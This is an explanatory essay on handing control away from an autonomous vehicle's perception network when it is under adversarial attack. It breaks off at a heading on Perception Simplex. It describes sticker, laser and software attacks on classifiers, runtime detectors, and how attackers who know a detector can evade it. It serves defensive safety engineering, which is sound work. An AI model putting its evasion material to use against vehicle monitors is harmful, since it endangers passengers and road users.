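# Fail-safe handoff in autonomous vehicles when the perception network is under attack

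## The proposal and the driving system it would change

An autonomous vehicle carries cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Its perception network consists of neural networks that use the sensor data to recognise road users, lanes and signs. Any part of it that assigns a label such as "stop sign" is a classifier. Someone can make the network give a wrong output by deliberately changing a scene, a sensor signal or a digital image, which researchers call an adversarial attack. In a fail-safe handoff, which is one response to such attacks, the vehicle stops using the network's output for driving decisions once its recognition looks unreliable, and a simpler onboard system or a remote operator takes over.

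A very condensed version of this idea comes from Almutairi and Barnawi (2023), in *Securing DNN for smart vehicles*, a survey of attacks and defences in the *Journal of Engineering and Applied Science* ("DNN" stands for deep neural network). In their closing pages on future research they ask for countermeasures in case the classifier comes under attack, and list three:

- isolate the classifier from decisions and wait for a central authority to act;
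- update the system over 5G, the mobile network standard, to double-check final decisions;
- let a central authority control the vehicle remotely.

That is nearly the whole proposal. Almutairi and Barnawi do not say what evidence of an attack, or how much of it, should cause the classifier to be cut off. They also give no timing, though a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres for every second it waits. They do not specify what the vehicle sends, who answers, or what happens if nobody does. It is unclear whether they mean three alternatives or three stages of one procedure, and they tested none of it. The closest thing to an experiment in their survey is an earlier system that sent road images over 5G to a nearby server for checking, which they note had no backup if the link or the server failed.

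The idea is still worth considering because nobody has a classifier that resists every attack. Almutairi and Barnawi point out that adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked images, does not stop new kinds of attack. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) suggest that the weakness may lie in how these networks draw boundaries between categories, not just in poor training. If that's right, a vehicle needs a plan for when its classifier is wrong.

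### From the camera to the brakes

The usual driving system has four stages. Sensing collects raw data. Perception turns the data into a list of objects with labels and positions. Planning uses that list to choose a path and speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

As a car approaches a stop sign at a junction, the camera delivers images, the classifier finds the sign in them, and the planner receives an entry that amounts to "stop sign, 40 metres ahead". The planner reduces the target speed to zero at the line, and the controller brakes. In an example that Almutairi and Barnawi use, somebody has altered the sign so that the classifier labels it as a 45 mph speed limit. If *x* is the clean image, *ε* the alteration and *f* the classifier, then *f*(*x*) = "stop sign" but *f*(*x* + *ε*) = "speed limit 45". They define an attack as successful when the network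 gives the wrong label with high confidence, so the confidence score offers little warning.

The error enters the driving decision when perception passes its list of detected objects to the planner. Everything after that point works correctly, but the list is missing the stop sign. The planner therefore doesn't plan a stop, and the controller holds the planned speed. Self-tests of the camera and the brakes would not reveal the error, because both are working.

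One wrong label does not necessarily lead to a missed stop, though. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the sign recognition of four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, but an attack that did work could succeed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

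Wang and colleagues think that one major cause of the gap is what they call spatial memorisation. Once the system has detected a sign, it stores the type and position until the car has passed the spot. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the camera might otherwise detect it, while an attacker who wants to make a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments and each is independent of the others. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment then succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that produces a false sign 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Successive camera images resemble each other, so the moments are not really independent and the real numbers will differ, but hiding a sign is still harder than making one appear. Wang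 and colleagues found that some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less once spatial memorisation was taken into account.

Other parts of a vehicle can also overrule a bad prediction. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed printed patterns in a driving simulator and tested three complete driving programs against them. Most earlier work had tested networks in isolation. Two of the programs have a rule based on satellite positioning: if the network's predicted path points too far from the next point on the route, the program steers towards the route point instead. Attacks meant to push a car out of its lane had to overcome such rules, as well as the controllers that turn a path into steering. Attacks meant to stop the car transferred more easily between programs. This is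 a concern for a proposal that begins with waiting, because an attacker may only want the car to stop.

The four-stage picture also makes isolating a network look easier than it is. In the nine open-source programs that Wong and colleagues catalogue, the main network outputs a path or direct control commands, with no separate list of labelled objects for a planner to use. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, describe an industry trend towards such end-to-end designs, in which camera images may determine the vehicle's behaviour directly. An engineer can remove a sign classifier from a modular system and leave the rest running, but in an end-to-end system the suspect network does most of the driving, so removing it leaves very little to control the vehicle while it waits.

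### What the attacker touches

In a scene attack, the attacker alters the vehicle's surroundings with stickers, posters, road markings or printed text, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. The sensor data is accurate and the software is intact, but the network misinterprets the scene. A person looking at the same camera image will usually still recognize the stop sign, so a remote human is a good remedy for this kind of attack. Attackers keep finding new targets as driving models change. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* describes 2026 research in which a sign with the word "Proceed" could direct a driving model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The tests used simulation and a miniature robotic car.

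Attacks on the sensors corrupt the data before any network receives it. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the beam*, studied directed laser light that puts misleading patterns into a camera's image and disrupts object detection, without the constant adjustment that earlier versions of the attack needed. False satellite signals similarly corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its position. In these attacks the remote operator loses the advantage, because the control room receives the same corrupted data. A sensor of another type may still be trustworthy, and a vehicle can check by comparing lidar and camera data. But *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of perception attacks, describes attacks that are harder to detect because they keep the camera and lidar data consistent with each other.

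An intruder in the vehicle's software may be able to change the perception output, the planner's commands or the messages on the vehicle's internal network. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) covers 649 distinct vulnerabilities in connected vehicles, which reviewers confirmed through steps that included reproduction on real vehicles. Some are in the telematics box, the unit that links the car to the outside world, which earlier classifications had left out. A central authority would probably have to reach the car through this same unit. Isolating the classifier after such an intrusion may achieve nothing, because it may be the only part that still works.

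The three-line remedy suits the altered sign best. It suits a blinded camera only if other sensors can fill the gap, and it hardly suits a compromised computer at all unless the backup and the remote link run on hardware that the intruder has not reached.

### Who drives, and who helps from a distance

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a human must watch the road even when the system steers and controls speed. At level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, the system also handles its own failures within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. Level 5 is not limited to particular conditions. Robotaxis such as those of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, are level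 4.

Handoff to a distant authority matters most at level 4, because there may be no one on board to take the wheel. In their risk assessment, Pavlitska and colleagues give misclassification caused by an attacker the worst rating for controllability, reasoning that vehicles at level 4 and above have no driver to fall back on.

The SAE standard also separates two kinds of remote help, which Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) detail in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*. In remote assistance, a distant person supplies information or advice, such as a new route around an obstruction, when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. The automated driving system keeps driving throughout, and the answer need not arrive in real time. In remote driving, the distant person performs some or all of the driving in real time. Bogdoll and colleagues add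 that a level 4 vehicle stays at level 4 while it receives assistance, but drops to level 1 or 2 if a remote driver has to take over.

Remotely controlling the vehicle is remote driving. Waiting for a central authority sounds like remote assistance, but the fit is poor because assistance presupposes that the automated driving system is still performing the whole driving task, which under the standard includes detecting and responding to objects. A vehicle that has isolated its classifier may no longer be able to do this. A remote person might supply the missing label ("that's a stop sign"), but Bogdoll and colleagues call it unclear how to categorize such arrangements, since classifying objects looks like natural work for a remote assistant but the standard assigns it to the driving system. In practice, a vehicle without a working classifier needs a second means of perception before assistance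 is useful. Without one, someone has to drive it remotely, or it has to bring itself to a safe stop, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition.

### Candidates for the central authority

Almutairi and Barnawi do not identify the central authority. The obvious candidate is the fleet operator's control centre, which already has staff, a data link to each vehicle and responsibility for the service. However, it may not be equipped to drive vehicles remotely. A table of company schemes that Bogdoll and colleagues compiled in 2021 lists forms of remote assistance, but no remote driving, for Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nissan.

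A security operations centre, the team that watches a company's computer systems for intruders, would be better placed to notice that several cars had misread the same junction in one afternoon, but its analysts would not normally have the training or the controls to move a car. An edge server, a computer close to the mobile network's antennas, could recheck an image faster than any person. But it would probably run a neural network too, and attacks made for one network often fool another, a property Almutairi and Barnawi discuss as transferability. A public traffic authority could confirm which signs are supposed to be at a junction and has a legitimacy that a private company lacks, but it would need a live connection to every operator's vehicles before it could act on any of them.

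Of these, only the fleet control centre could plausibly make a decision about a particular car during its trip for now. The others make more sense as sources of information for the centre.

### How often attacks happen

To show that the problem is urgent, Almutairi and Barnawi state that autonomous vehicles have 9.1 accidents per million miles, a higher rate than human drivers, and that the main reason is the frequency of attacks on classifiers. The evidence does not support this. They cite a review of how researchers test machine-learning systems for the cause, which is an unlikely source of evidence about why crashes happen. They cite a legal news site for the rate, but the number matches one in Schoettle and Sivak's *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (2015), very likely its original source.

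Schoettle and Sivak counted 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles of self-driving up to September 2015. All 11 involved Google's cars, which were not at fault in any of them. In eight, another driver hit the Google car from behind, and in eight the Google car was stationary or moving at no more than 5 mph. Ordinary vehicles had 1.9 crashes per million miles, but after an adjustment for unreported crashes, the margins of error for the two groups overlapped. These crashes provide no evidence about attacks on classifiers.

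A later case supports the same conclusion. In 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road near Phoenix, as Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* recounts. Misclassification contributed to her death, but Almutairi and Barnawi list the case under errors in trained networks, not attacks.

There seems to be no public record of anyone fooling the classifier of a robotaxi fleet in service, but such an attack could go unnoticed. A car that ran a stop sign because of a few stickers would look much like one that ran it because of a software fault, unless somebody inspected the sign. Researchers have shown effects on real vehicles, but under controlled conditions. The experiments in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) took place on closed roads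 in an industrial park, with one team member holding a remote emergency brake. According to *SoK*, the field still lacks a comprehensive evaluation of perception attacks in changing, real-world surroundings.

Actual attacks on robotaxis have been much cruder. Waymo cars were a target for graffiti and arson during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes a San Francisco man who in 2024 tried to cover the sensors of a stopped car with passengers inside, which effectively disabled it. In January 2026 another man blocked a Waymo in the city, punched its windows and threatened to kill the three people in it. They called the company's support line, where staff stayed on the phone but would not direct the car away while someone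 was standing close to it. The car remained there for about six minutes, until the man moved far enough away for it to drive on by itself.

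## Detecting an attack on the classifier

The passengers in that Waymo could see the man attacking it and phone for help. Few passengers would notice stickers on a stop sign, so the vehicle has to detect that kind of attack itself. The component for this is a runtime monitor, which checks during driving whether another component is still trustworthy.

Much of the research on monitoring neural networks concerns inputs that differ from the training data, such as fog or an unfamiliar animal on the road. Deliberate attacks need their own monitors because they are likely to fool generic ones, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues warn in their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). Most detectors designed for attacks compare two outputs that should match when there is no attack, on the assumption that an attacker who changes one will usually fail to change the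 other in the same way.

### Comparing an image with a simplified copy

Many attacks consist of small, precisely calculated changes to pixels. Coarsening the image slightly wipes out a lot of these changes, while a stop sign remains easy to recognise. The detector in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) therefore runs the same classifier on the original image and on simplified copies. One copy has fewer colour levels, one replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and one averages similar patches from a wider area. The procedure is short:

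1. Run the classifier on the original image *x*. The output *g*(*x*) is a list of probabilities, one for each possible label.
2. Run it on each simplified copy *x*′ and add up the absolute differences between the two lists: score = Σ |*g*(*x*)ᵢ − *g*(*x*′)ᵢ|. The score is 0 if the lists are identical, and 2 if the classifier is certain both times but of different labels.
3. Take the highest score among the copies, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

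The developer needs only clean images to set the threshold, which is the value that no more than 5% of them exceed. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the threshold was 1.2128.

Suppose a classifier gives an altered stop sign a probability of 0.05 for "stop sign", 0.93 for "speed limit 45" and 0.02 for anything else. On a smoothed copy of the image, the probabilities change to 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The score is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.80 + 0.83 + 0.03 = 1.66, which is high enough to set off the alarm. A clean sign whose probabilities change from 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06 scores 0.14.

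On ImageNet, this method caught 86% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 8.3% of clean images. It caught only 43% and 64% of attacks from two older methods, probably because they make larger changes that survive the simplification. This suggests it would do poorly on the road, because a sticker covers many adjacent pixels and a 2 × 2 median filter mostly removes isolated specks. The 2017 tests used single images, without video or a vehicle.

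### Checking one frame against the next

Consecutive frames from a car's camera should be consistent with each other. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses this consistency to find attacked frames in video. It estimates the optical flow, meaning how far each pixel has moved since an earlier frame. It then shifts the earlier frame's pixels accordingly to predict the current frame, and runs the network on both the predicted and the real frame. For object detection, it matches each box the network draws in the predicted frame with the box in the real frame that overlaps it most. If the average overlap is low, the real frame is suspect.

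The method detected more than 95% of attacked frames, and each check took between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds. At 30 frames a second, 12 new frames arrive during the slowest check. Detection improved when the method compared each frame with more earlier ones. When Xiao and colleagues made the changes to the image unusually strong, their measure of detection performance for objects rose from 83.5% with one earlier frame to about 95% with five.

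We can conclude little from these results about an altered stop sign. The overlap measure ignores labels, so a stop sign detected in the same box but labeled as a speed limit sign would not affect the score. An attack that differs from frame to frame is also easier to catch than a sticker, which is there in every frame. Man, Muller and colleagues similarly note in *That Person Moves Like A Car* that a printed patch can keep the optical flow consistent over many frames.

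Lidar data allows a similar check on physical movement. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a 2021 paper, describes a prototype that compares the objects lidar detects with those expected from how everything was moving a moment earlier. Fake cars often fail the comparison. The prototype had a 98% success rate at detecting them and ran 41 times a second, fast enough for live use.

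### Checking the label against motion and other sensors

In 2023, Man and colleagues introduced a detector that checks whether an object's shape and movement match its label. The vehicle's tracking software already follows each object and draws a box around it in every frame. A small second network receives only the sequence of boxes, without the image, and uses their shape and movement to classify the object as a car, pedestrian, bicycle and so on. If its answer differs from the classifier's label after at least five frames, or 0.17 seconds, the detector raises an alarm. For example, an attacker might mount a screen on the back of a car so that the vehicle behind classifies it as a person, but the object would still be too wide for a person and moving at the speed of highway traffic.

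The detector caught nearly all simulated attacks of this kind when the attacker didn't know about it. In tests with a real monitor or projector on a moving vehicle, it caught 43 of 45 attacks, including some by attackers who knew about it. It also raised false alarms on about 5% of ordinary objects. *VOGUES*, a 2024 detector, instead checks whether an object's parts behave consistently over time. It caught about 97% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 3.3%.

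A stop sign and a speed limit sign both stand still, so motion cannot distinguish them. Other sensors don't help much either, because lidar can confirm that there is a flat object on a pole, but only a camera can read what is on it, as Chen, Monteuuis and Petit note in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Comparing sensors is more useful for establishing whether an object exists and where it is. If a pedestrian appears in the camera image but not in the lidar data, the camera may have picked up a projection. For signs, Man and colleagues point to earlier work that checks whether colour, text and shape fit the label. For example, a stop sign has to be octagonal.

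Chen and colleagues compensate for having a single camera by giving the same image to two networks, one that draws boxes around objects and one that marks their outlines. A detection is consistent if both networks find an object in the same place, with enough overlap (50%, for example), and give it the same label. If *D* is the share of the first network's detections that are consistent and *S* is the same share for the second, the image scores *C* = 2*DS*/(*D* + *S*). A score below a chosen threshold means a probable attack. A threshold of 0.75 would flag clean images, while 0.2 would let attacks through.

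The best pairs of networks separated clean from attacked driving images almost perfectly. Surprisingly, the networks in each of these pairs had similar designs. An attack on one also affected the other but caused different errors, such as a different number of false objects.

However, the main tests used attacks that disturbed detections across the whole image. Suppose a street scene contains 20 objects and the two networks agree on all of them except one altered stop sign. Then *D* and *S* are both 19/20 and *C* is 0.95, so the image looks clean. A detector for altered signs may therefore need to score each object separately. But Chen and colleagues report that their system detected a physical patch meant to disrupt sign detection, so the problem may be smaller in practice than this calculation suggests.

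### Timing and control signals

An attack can leave traces outside the image, for example in how long the computer takes over each frame or how the car steers. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, measured such traces on small robot cars. A neural network used images from a single camera to predict the point on the track to steer towards. They ran each version of an attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack in each run.

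The tests covered five classes of attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters the image in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step to find a stronger alteration. In a man-in-the-middle attack, an intruder changes either the images going into the network or the steering values coming out. Denial of service delays or drops frames. In the phantom attack, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track. The steering figures below are average deviations from normal steering, on the controller's scale.

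| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| FGSM | 0.272 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| PGD | 0.419 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Man-in-the-middle: noisy images | 0.196 | +8.4% | −1.2% |
| Man-in-the-middle: synthetic images | 0.342 | +9.0% | −0.8% |
| Man-in-the-middle: false steering values | 0.723 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| Denial of service: delay | 0.067 | +1,317% | −75.4% |
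| Denial of service: dropped frames | 0.083 | +25.3% | −74.8% |
| Phantom lane lines | 0.274 | −6.5% | +4.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that each class of attack has distinct effects, which a monitor could use to identify the attack and choose a response. Denial of service slows everything down but barely affects the steering, whereas false steering values disrupt the steering but cause little slowdown.

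The evidence that timing can reveal attacks on the classifier is weaker than the table suggests. PGD greatly increased processing time because the car's own processor was computing the attack as the car drove. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign has done that computation beforehand on another computer, so the car would show no extra load. The phantom attack didn't slow the car's computer at all, yet it pushed the steering off course about as far as FGSM did. A printed pattern that an attacker had computed with FGSM would probably produce the same timing readings as the phantom attack.

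Timing monitors would be more useful against attacks meant to slow the computer down. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) includes SlowTrack, which alters images to delay object detection and tracking. It succeeded in causing crashes 95% of the time.

Steering is also hard to use as a warning on a real road because it changes at every bend. A monitor would need the correct steering for comparison, which the suspect network is supposed to compute.

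The cars in this experiment drove at 1–2 metres per second, roughly walking pace, under controlled lighting. Above 3 metres per second, normal driving became so unsteady that the attacks were harder to pick out. The cars had no defences and no second sensor to check the camera against. Nguyen and colleagues did not build an alarm, so there is no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The network predicted a steering point and did not classify signs. Some of the measurements varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation for false steering values of 0.708, almost as large as the average.

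### Attackers who know the detector

The main objection to all these detectors is that an attacker can search for an image that both fools the classifier and passes the detector's check. Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detection methods this way in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to be pessimistic about detection. Suppose a detector accepts clean images and rejects every misclassified image within a distance *ε* of a clean one. That detector could be used to build a classifier that resists all changes up to *ε*/2. The classifier would search everything within *ε*/2 of a suspect image for an image the detector accepts, and use that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within range. The image it finds is within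 *ε* of the original, so if its label were wrong, the detector would have rejected it. The search would take far too long to be practical. Still, anyone who claims to detect all small attacks is also claiming, more or less, to know how to build a classifier that resists them, and nobody has managed that.

In their own tests, the early detectors had mixed results against attackers who knew about them. Xiao and colleagues found that their detection rate hardly fell when the attacker had access to the detector. In *Feature Squeezing*, an attacker who knew the defence and could change pixels without limit succeeded on 68% of images of handwritten digits. Adding randomness to the simplification cut this to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for several settings at once got back to about 47%. The paper's main reply is that the successful images were often visibly distorted, and that success fell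 to 1% or less under a conventional limit on how far each pixel may change. This reply is weak for a vehicle because no person normally inspects the camera images, which is why Man and colleagues drop such limits.

A more promising defence is to force the attacker to tamper with something outside the image. When attackers knew about the motion check, Man and colleagues detected about 86% of attacks that used the largest patch. They then gave the second network the car's own speed and its speed relative to the other object. This raised detection to 99% in a simulated test, because a "person" who stays just ahead of a fast-moving car would have to be running at the car's speed. Detection fell to 73% if the attacker also controlled the speed sensor and the lidar, but tampering with the speed sensor requires getting within a few centimetres of the vehicle. *VOGUES* also reports that evading its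 defence takes changes 30 times stronger than those needed in earlier attacks on object tracking.

The results from 2026 are encouraging but not decisive. Chen and colleagues designed an attack that disrupts both of their networks while pushing the two outputs to agree. The average consistency score under this attack was 0.52, compared with 0.1 or less for attacks on one network and 0.91 for clean images. The detector still achieved an AUC of 0.95, which means that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one 95% of the time. A detector with that AUC can still produce many false alarms or miss many attacks at any particular threshold. Chen and colleagues also say that the formula behind their attack could be improved, so others may design a stronger one.

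*AD²* (2026), which detects interference with camera signals in end-to-end driving systems, did not test attackers who knew about the detector. It argues that they would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which are difficult to produce amid background noise. This argument is reasonable for that kind of attack but doesn't apply to a printed sticker.

A detector can make attacks harder, especially if it relies on a measurement that the attacker can't easily reach. But the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the classifier is right.

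### When a wrong label changes the driving

Even a perfect attack detector would raise alarms about attacks that don't affect the driving. Some commercial cars have a memory for signs, and tracking software also filters out many brief errors. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a tracker usually starts following an object only after several consecutive detections, and drops it only after several consecutive misses. An attack that targets detection alone therefore has to succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames (two seconds at 30 frames a second) to have a significant effect. For stop signs, *AdROD* (2026) cites earlier tests which suggest that a car breaks a traffic rule only if detection keeps failing over multiple frames.

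An attack that fools the detector may not change how the car drives. Nguyen and colleagues cite 2023 research in which attacks made the detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but did not change what a complete driving system did. According to *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, the attacks had not properly accounted for how fast the car can brake and steer or where its sensors are. For example, if the detector loses a stop sign at 80 metres and finds it again at 50, a slow car still has plenty of room to stop.

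But a short attack can be enough if it exploits the tracker. Ma and colleagues designed a patch that erases an object's box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the object to the false box and calculates that the object is moving. If the attack succeeds for a few frames, it can distort the tracking for dozens, so that a car ahead seems to be moving out of the vehicle's path, or a car at the roadside seems to be moving into that path. The patch worked 77.5% of the time on a real vehicle. In a simulator running Apollo, Baidu's driving software, it caused collisions or unnecessary emergency stops in 81.3% of cases on average. End-to-end systems may also be vulnerable to brief attacks. *AD²* reports simulations in which disturbing only some of the frames made the driving significantly worse.

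This makes it hard to choose a trigger. An alarm set off by any wrong label will make the vehicle react to many harmless errors, while one that requires a long series of wrong labels will miss attacks like the one on the tracker. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions rather than unusual inputs. For a vehicle, it makes sense to also consider whether the error would change what the car does.

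The vehicle could plan the next few seconds twice, once with the suspect label and once with the most plausible alternative. If the sign applies only to a side street, both plans will be the same, and the vehicle can record the disagreement and continue. If only one plan stops at the line, the vehicle has to respond at once, for example by switching to a backup. However, this method needs a source for the alternative label, and an end-to-end system may have no labels to swap. Waiting until the plans differ also leaves the vehicle less distance in which to respond.

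An attacker who wants to stop the car can do so more easily by deliberately setting off the alarm. The more sensitive the detector is, the easier this becomes.

### False alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms in a car, because the car processes so many frames. At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them would raise 108 false alarms an hour, or nearly two a minute. At the 5% target in *Feature Squeezing*, it would raise 5,400 an hour. The 5% rate for the motion check applies to objects, not frames, but a car that passes 200 objects an hour would still get ten false alarms an hour.

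Because attacks are rare, even a good detector could give mostly false alarms. Nobody knows how often attacks happen, but suppose there is one per million hours of driving, and a detector catches 90% of them with one false alarm per thousand hours. Over a million hours, it would give on average 0.9 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.09% of its alarms would be real. Catching every attack would raise that only to 0.1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could give no more than about one false alarm per million hours.

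One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several suspicious frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall exponentially with the number of frames required. The table is for a car travelling at 50 km/h and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, with the delay measured from the first suspicious frame.

| Suspicious frames in a row | Average time between false alarms | Added delay | Distance travelled |
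|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 hours | 0.03 s | 0.5 m |
| 3 | 9,300 hours | 0.07 s | 0.9 m |
| 5 | 9 billion hours | 0.13 s | 1.9 m |

The last row is unrealistically good, because whatever caused a false alarm in one frame, such as low sun or a faded sign, is usually still there 33 milliseconds later. Suppose the detector still flags 0.1% of frames, but a flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 108 flagged frames an hour then come in about 11 runs, with an average length of ten frames. Requiring five in a row still leaves about seven false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one per thousand hours would take about 90 in a row, which is three seconds. In that time the car travels about 41 metres, more than the 40 metres to the stop sign in the earlier example.

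Waiting for several flagged frames in a row can also cause the detector to miss attacks. If it flags each attacked frame with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that it flags three given frames in a row is only 73%. Requiring any three out of five raises the chance to 99%, but slightly lengthens the delay and causes somewhat more false alarms. A better way to reduce false alarms may be to require agreement between checks that fail for different reasons. For example, low sun can confuse two networks that share a camera, but it doesn't affect the car's speed sensor.

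Most alarms will probably be false however the developer sets the detection rule, so the response must be safe even when there is no attack. On most roads, the vehicle can safely slow down a little while it checks the sign again. Braking hard in fast traffic is dangerous if the alarm is false, so it would need much stronger evidence.

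## Isolating the classifier and driving on a backup

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can stay safe without the suspect output. Almutairi and Barnawi propose isolating the classifier, but engineers could isolate anything from a single label to the whole automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving.

### How much to cut off

| What the vehicle ignores | What it can still do | What it loses |
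|---|---|---|
| One label | Drive normally, treating the object as unknown or assuming the more cautious label | Certainty about one object |
| One network, such as the sign classifier | Follow lanes, avoid obstacles and obey signs stored in its map | New and temporary signs |
| One sensor, such as the camera | Detect solid objects with lidar and radar | Signs, traffic light colours and most lane markings |
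| The whole automated driving system | Brake, and perhaps steer along a short path, using a separate controller | Almost everything that requires an understanding of the scene |

Ignoring one label disrupts driving the least. If the sign at a junction might be a stop sign, the vehicle can assume that it is, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes only a few seconds. Similarly, when a classifier can't tell whether an object is a car or a truck, Ferreira and colleagues suggest using the broader label "vehicle". They also describe a method intended to recover the original label after an attack by excluding the label the attack produced.

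Changing the label is one of several responses to an alarm in their survey. The most common is to switch to a simpler controller that does not use the faulty network. The vehicle can also try to improve the prediction immediately by cleaning the image or substituting another sensor or network. Cleaning works when the type of noise is known, such as haze or water drops, so it's less promising for a sticker designed to fool the classifier. The vehicle can also store the suspicious images for developers to label and use in retraining the network, but that doesn't help on the current trip.

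A vehicle can also stop using one source of information and rely on another. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) presents a defence for cars whose position estimate is under attack. It checks the estimate against the lane lines that the camera detects, and if they disagree, it stops the car within its lane. In tests on recorded sensor data, the car never ended up straddling a lane line. The backup is a camera-based perception network, so the defence would be unreliable if someone had also painted false lane lines.

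Cutting off the whole automated driving system makes sense if an intruder may have changed its software, or if one end-to-end network does most of the driving. The vehicle then needs a second system that can at least avoid a collision.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a well-established design for such a second system. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. It has three parts:

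- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, which normally drives but which nobody can prove safe;
- a safe controller, which is simple enough to verify and may do little more than stop the vehicle;
- a monitor, which switches to the safe controller when necessary.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) uses the analogy of a driving instructor with a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The student can drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

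The switching rule follows from this: the backup must take over while it can still avoid a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d*. It can brake at rate *a*, the backup needs time *L* to react, and the monitor checks the situation every *T* seconds. With a safety margin *m*, the monitor has to switch as soon as

*d* ≤ *v*(*L* + *T*) + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*.

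The formula includes *T* because the next check might come too late. If *L* and *T* are both 0.1 seconds, *a* is 7.5 m/s² and *m* is 1 metre, a car travelling at 50 km/h must switch at least 17 metres before the obstacle. At 100 km/h, it must switch at least 58 metres before.

For more complicated motion, engineers calculate the set of states from which the backup can recover. Nesti and colleagues did this for a pole that a motorised arm keeps upright. The state *x* consists of two angles and their rates of change. The monitor uses a matrix *P* to calculate *x*ᵀ*Px*, which is 0 when the pole is in balance and 1 at the edge of the region where the backup is expected to recover it. The monitor switches to the backup when the value reaches 1. Strictly, it should check the predicted next state, since a single bad command could push the pole out of this region. Nesti and colleagues omitted that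 check because computing time was short and their estimate of the region was cautious.

Musau and colleagues used a different method on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their monitor calculates every position the car could reach in the next few moments, allowing for uncertainty, and switches to the backup if any of those positions overlaps an obstacle or the predicted positions of another car. The prediction assumes that the other car will keep its speed and direction.

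A monitor could guarantee safety by always using the backup, but the vehicle would hardly get anywhere. The more cautious the estimate of what the backup can handle, the less the main controller drives. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that chooses among several backup controllers during operation, so the main controller can keep driving in more situations.

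All these rules depend on knowing where the vehicle and the obstacles are. The pendulum has sensors that measure its angles directly, but a car usually gets this information from its perception network. If an attack removes a parked lorry from the list of objects, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear and won't switch to the backup. A car therefore needs a separate way to detect obstacles.

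### Perception Simplex

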